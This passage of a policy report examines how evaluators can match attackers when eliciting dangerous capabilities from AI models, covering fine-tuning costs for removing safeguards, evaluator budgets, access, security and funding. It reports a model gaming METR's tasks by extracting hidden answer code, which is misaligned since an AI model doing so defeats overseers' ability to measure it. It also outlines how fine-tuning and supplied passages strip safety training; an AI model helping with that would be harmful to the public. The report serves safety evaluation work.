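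That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At $4.50 per chip-hour, it would cost around $150, well within a hobbyist's $1,000. The same training on a model with 100 billion parameters would take roughly 500 chip-hours and cost about $2,200. The ten-person group in the earlier conversion had 22,000 hours to adapt its model. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very much, since someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

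They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The public datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and those contain fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Dangerous material itself could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. This would stop most hobbyists, and it fits the earlier estimate that a criminal group would run out of skilled labour before chips. It would be a much smaller obstacle for a state that already employs the experts.

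An attacker can also hand the model the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a relevant passage in front of them. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. (An attacker who can already find the right passages may not need much help from a model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.)

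Filtering may work less well for models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a study in which harmful knowledge could persist in such models after filtering, and common techniques could recover it.

The 10,000 steps are a minimum for budgeting, because the researchers did not continue until the safeguard failed. An attacker would have needed more than about $150 to succeed with that attack on that small model. A developer who reports that a safeguard "withstood fine-tuning" should give the number of steps and tokens and the cost, so that others can compare them with an attacker's resources.

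### How many developers do this

Few developers seem to test open-weight models in ways suited to such models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family among the releases without tamper-resistant safeguards.

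*TamperBench* (2026) observes that testing only the original model makes its safeguards look better than they are. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreak prompts, but added that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards whatever the score.

Thinking Machines, a US developer, did follow OpenAI's example with its Inkling models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned variants of the models to assess what would happen if someone removed the safety training. It also hired outside testers, who found no capability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models. This is the comparative argument OpenAI used, so it has the same weakness when many developers rely on it in turn.

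In China, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI jointly wrote a framework (Tse and colleagues) under which developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Developers should treat these worst-case tests as a necessary step before release. If the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, they should release the model in stages, or withhold the weights and offer access in other ways.

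Z.AI first had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The partners had good reason to be careful, because GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

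Z.AI had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Wallace and colleagues had trained gpt-oss on hacking tasks to imitate an attacker, while Z.AI did similar work to improve its product. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets that training free. For models like this, the evaluators' baseline already includes much of what an attacker would once have had to pay for, and the attacker can spend the whole budget on improving the model further.

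### What one team's failure can establish

Evaluators who fine-tune the weights have as much access as any attacker, so the inability argument depends only on whether their budget is large enough. OpenAI tried an early version of its method on the closed model o4-mini, which shows that developers can prepare for the theft of a closed model's weights in the same way. OpenAI's framework doesn't require this for every closed model.

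Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on what a downstream actor could extract. O'Brien and colleagues say that adversarial tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. Both can be right because the type of bound depends on the attacker's resources. OpenAI's result is a reasonable upper bound for a criminal group with less computing power, worse training software and no better data than OpenAI, but only a lower bound for an attacker who surpasses OpenAI in any of the three.

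A state would probably not have had better training methods than OpenAI in 2025, but Wallace and colleagues list several steps they did not take that such an attacker might. Their hacking data included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolds, and they did not try restoring the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Some evidence suggests that restoring this text would not have helped much. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, and the two models did about equally well on biology tests after the researchers removed their refusals. But the researchers acknowledge that adding the missing documents back might work better than the training they used, and a patient state has the resources to try it.

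State attackers are a problem even for developers who keep their weights private. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight developer with a model of similar ability would need considerably more evidence than Anthropic had to rule this out.

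The result is also dated, and an attacker today would probably start with a newer model. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss at hacking, such as poor time management. The study is therefore more useful now as a method to repeat on each new model than as evidence of what attackers can do.

### Whether more effort would make biology much more dangerous

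Some AI researchers suspect that open-weight models could give much more help with biological weapons after a moderate amount of extra work. Developers have put far more effort into coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than into coaching a beginner through an experiment. Capabilities that are hard to check may therefore be under-elicited. If so, the models' scores understate the danger, because attackers can do the extra work in private.

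OpenAI's results only partly support this. Its training substantially raised several biology scores, but most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which take few resources. Extra data on debugging protocols did not bring the model up to expert level. However, the training dataset was small, and the question-and-answer tests did not measure how much further a beginner would get in a laboratory with the model's help, which is what the High threshold concerns.

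The opposing view is that laboratory skill and materials limit an attacker more than the model does. Someone has to obtain the organism, handle it correctly and notice when something has gone wrong. Two of the benchmarks concern such practical problems, and the fine-tuned model fell short of experts on both. OpenAI adds that a text-only model has limited use for laboratory work that depends on seeing what is happening.

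These scores support the opposing view less than they appear to. A strong expert got only 36.4% on the unpublished protocols, so a model could fall short of experts and still help a beginner a lot. A beginner who would solve almost none of these problems alone could gain from a model that solved a fifth of them. An attacker could also avoid gpt-oss's inability to process images by choosing an open-weight model that accepts them. The need for materials is a better reason for reassurance, because fine-tuning can't supply them.

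How much the extra elicitation matters probably depends on what the attacker already has. The danger may increase most from a group between a lone novice and a state weapons programme, with a laboratory and some training but gaps in its expertise. Evaluators could test this by giving a fine-tuned model to people with that background and measuring how far they get with harmless laboratory tasks, compared with a similar group that has only the internet.

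## Who has the money, time and access to match an attacker?

OpenAI could imitate a well-funded attacker against gpt-oss-120b because it already had the weights, the training software and plenty of chips. Government institutes and nonprofits mostly work with a model through an interface the developer controls, for as long as the developer allows. Intelligence agencies, though, know more than developers do about the people who might misuse the model.

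### The resources the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists what developers must give the teams that evaluate their models for serious risks. Each team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Members might show this with a PhD or three years of relevant work.

| Resource | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
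| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activity, raw outputs and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | Specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for example at least 20 business days for most |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| People | Adequate staff, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores |

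Time is the only resource with a set figure, 20 business days. The others need only be "adequate" or appropriate. Since Appendix 3.2 requires developers to match the relevant attacker, "adequate" should mean enough to do what that attacker could do. The ten-person criminal group in the earlier conversion put 87 staff-weeks into working on the model. To match that in 20 business days, or four working weeks, evaluators would need about 22 people working full time, assuming they could divide the work evenly.

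Developers who sign the Code must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate resources. They are exempt if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one whose risks were acceptable, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The developer may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff, which is a weak check because the evaluators want the work.

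### What evaluators have

Developers seldom publish what they spend on elicitation. AISI and METR publish some figures about themselves.

| | Developers | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Elicitation budgets seldom published | £66 million a year | Donations and a small EU contract |
| Technical staff | Seldom published for elicitation | More than 100 | 25 listed |
| Computing | Their own | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | Free tokens from developers |
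| Access | Everything, including the weights | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release |
| Knowledge of attackers | Misuse they detect on their own services | Links with national security agencies | Limited, since METR mainly studies loss of control |

AISI's annual funding is several times the $10 million budget that RAND assigns to an OC4 operation, such as one by a state-sponsored group, but less than a tenth of the $1 billion for OC5. That funding also has to cover every model and risk that AISI studies. The £1.5 billion is the value of whole computing programmes, which suggests that AISI could get chips for a large test but doesn't show how many AISI uses.

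Even a nonprofit may be able to afford enough chips to match a criminal gang. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, lists in *Funders* a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, three times what the ten-person group had for chips. The same donor gave it another $22.7 million for general support in October.

Skilled people are harder to get. The 22 evaluators would make up nearly all of METR's listed technical staff, or about a fifth of AISI's. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR co-founder Beth Barnes called hiring the central constraint on METR's growth. She added that fundraising limits hiring to some degree, especially because AI companies' pay has risen so much. AISI also pays less than the private sector, although *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government.

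Leading developers could easily match the gang's computing power. Its 44,000 chip-hours are about 2% of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. But a developer that can afford 22 evaluators may still assign only three, because the others could be working on its next product.

### How long they get

Charnock and colleagues reported that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, a quarter of the 20 business days in the Code.

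The US government may get longer. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. A team that gets the full 30 days would have about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the Code suggests. However, 30 days is the order's maximum, while the Code describes 20 business days as a minimum that suits most tests.

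The 30 days also end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public can use it. The government could then have more time before the general release if the developer agrees. The length of access was evidently contested, since BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, lists it as one of two notable differences between the signed order and a draft rejected in May.

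The framework covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates based on a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was excellent at biology but ordinary at hacking would presumably not be covered.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation process that usually takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators first set up access and study how the model behaves, then choose a scaffold and fix easy failures on a small set of tasks. Next they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take about a day, but often the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Several people then review runs in which the model may have cheated.

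That schedule leaves little time to fine-tune the model or build a scaffold from scratch. Six runs also give only weak evidence that a model can't do a particular task. If it fails all six, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is still 39%. Six runs are reasonable for estimating a trend across more than a hundred tasks, as METR wants to do, but an evaluator who wanted to rule out one dangerous act would need far more.

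AISI faces the same problem with long cyber tests. On The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times with up to 100 million tokens, but ran some older models only five times with that limit. Ten failures in ten runs would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and five failures in five runs with a rate of up to 45%.

### What held recent evaluations back

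In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding scaffold. That is much more than a customer gets, but METR used the model through OpenAI's interface and did not have the weights.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

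| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. More tokens would not have helped much, because METR lacked tasks that were long enough and sufficiently resistant to cheating. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max earlier, it also relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and training.

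In its cyber tests, AISI stopped runs on The Last Ones at a token cap while models were still making progress, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The cap makes the models look less capable than they are, while the lack of defenders makes them look more capable, and nobody knows by how much.

AISI's access is also not guaranteed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. Anthropic had already declined once the month before. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models.

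By December AISI was publishing results for two new OpenAI models, and it expects to test other companies' models. Still, even with £66 million a year, it nearly had no new OpenAI or Anthropic models to test before release, and a larger budget would not have solved that.

### Letting developers supply the chips and the tuned model

Each kind of evaluator lacks something that another has, so they could divide the work. A developer could provide computing power, a helpful-only model and engineers who know how to fine-tune it, and an outside team could choose the tests and judge the results.

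ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a developer's tools can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with ARC Prize's standard scaffold. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a scaffold adapted to the provider's system, which kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. An evaluator who had only the standard scaffold would have spent $7,000 more and underestimated the model's score by 37 percentage points.

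The argument against this arrangement is that the developer has a conflict of interest. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on dangerous tasks, and could get one just by assigning inexperienced engineers to the fine-tuning. Some evidence suggests that developers judge their own work too generously. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

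The developer can also influence what outsiders publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information. OpenAI did not use this right to change any conclusion, and METR thought it reasonable for a company to check for trade secrets. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

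Outside teams can reduce the conflict by directing the fine-tuning themselves on the developer's chips. To detect careless or half-hearted work, they could first ask the developer's engineers to recover a hidden ability from a password-locked model. Published standards also help. METR staff contributed to two, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and STREAM covers what companies should disclose to show that their tests were rigorous.

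### The security cost of wider access

If outside evaluators held the weights, they would not need the developer's help, but the weights could be stolen from more places. Suppose ten organisations each hold a copy of a model, and each has an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A thief who took a copy fine-tuned for hacking would also get the evaluators' elicitation work.

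Protecting model weights is demanding even for a rich company. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted their saved copies and monitored everything the models did during internal use. A nonprofit with 25 technical staff would struggle to do the same. The Code requires developers to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, and outside evaluators must have proper security procedures.

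The safer option is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators do their fine-tuning there. But the developer could then watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. The Code therefore forbids developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission. That protects the tests but makes it harder for the developer to notice if someone on the evaluation team misuses a model that has no safeguards. The developer and the evaluators could agree to keep sealed logs and open them only after an incident.

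### Letting governments describe the attacker

Evaluators could also ask governments for better information about attackers. AISI is well placed to get it because it built its harder simulated networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ has served as its interim director. In the US, the NSA director's role in designating models brings in people who know the methods capable states use to break into computers.

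But classified tests are hard for anyone else to check. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, warns that developers may learn little about how the US government evaluates their models and will have limited ability to challenge a designation. The order sets no deadlines for the government to respond. A developer that doesn't know why its model passed or failed cannot easily improve its own elicitation. The NSA also runs hacking operations, so developers would be giving early access to an agency that might use the capability, though the order provides for restrictions on use.

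An agency could avoid much of this secrecy by disclosing an attacker's budget but not its methods. For example, it might tell evaluators to assume 15 engineers, nine months, 100,000 chip-hours and a private collection of 200 software flaws. The evaluators could match the first three figures and add a safety margin for the fourth. Disclosing these figures would reveal far less than disclosing the flaws, and it would give auditors the numbers the matching rule currently lacks.

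### Testing after release

Attackers can keep working on a model for years, so evaluators could also keep testing it after release. They would be under less pressure from the release date and could try scaffolds that others had built in the meantime. The Code already requires developers to monitor models on the market and to run lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life.

Evaluators who continue testing old models have less time for new ones. METR cites limited capacity as a reason for skipping some releases. As of its May 2026 update, it had no time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Late testing is also of little use for an open-weight model.

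The Code's exemption for similar models saves some of this effort. A developer can skip outside evaluation if a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on lightweight benchmarks and there is no other reason to think it riskier. But if evaluators under-elicited the reference model and missed a capability, later models may have it too, and nobody will have looked for it again. If the reference model loses its safe status, the developer has up to six months to find another or evaluate the newer model in full. Continued testing of reference models should be a priority because one discovery could change the verdict on several models.

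### Who should pay

Developers create the risk and expect to profit from the models, which is a good reason for them to pay for testing. But evaluators who depend on a developer's money may hesitate to report bad news. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant number of free tokens from developers. In the post on METR's funding, Barnes acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example.

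Governments can pay without that conflict, but they may also turn to the companies for support. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab. That is about three times AISI's annual funding. If the lab evaluates the two companies' models, it will need protection against either company withdrawing its support after an unwelcome result.

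### Whether a matching duty favours the richest developers

A test that matches an attacker costs about the same whatever the developer spent on training. Computing for the ten-person group cost $200,000. At $6,000 per staff-week, an invented but plausible figure, the 87 staff-weeks add $522,000, for a total of about $720,000.

| Training cost | Cost of matching the group, as a share of training cost |
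|---|---|
| $5 million | 14% |
| $100 million | 0.7% |
| $1 billion | 0.07% |

This covers one type of attacker and only as many attempts as the group itself would make. The 93,000 attempts needed to limit the group's chance of success to 5% would cost $5.8 million, more than it cost to train the cheapest model. A strict matching duty would therefore be a minor expense for the largest developers and could drive small ones out of the market.

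The exemption for similar models may add to established developers' advantage. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own earlier models to use them as references. To use another company's model, the developer would need detailed information about it, including its parameters. A newcomer has no earlier models and will rarely get that information about a rival's closed model.

The Code allows small firms to comply in simpler ways, and the EU's AI Office may help them arrange outside evaluations. The Code also encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Simpler reporting seems harmless, but weaker elicitation would be a mistake because cheap models can also be dangerous.

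A better solution would be to match each model's test to the resources of its plausible attackers and divide the bill according to what developers can afford. If the three models in the table each needed one $720,000 test, a levy of 0.2% of training costs would raise about $2.2 million, just enough to cover them. The smallest developer would pay $10,000 and the largest $2 million. Training cost is a poor guide to how much testing a model needs, but it could be a fair basis for the levy. A regulator could also use the levy to choose and pay the evaluators, so they would not depend on any one developer. The regulator would still need the legal power to get them access to the models.
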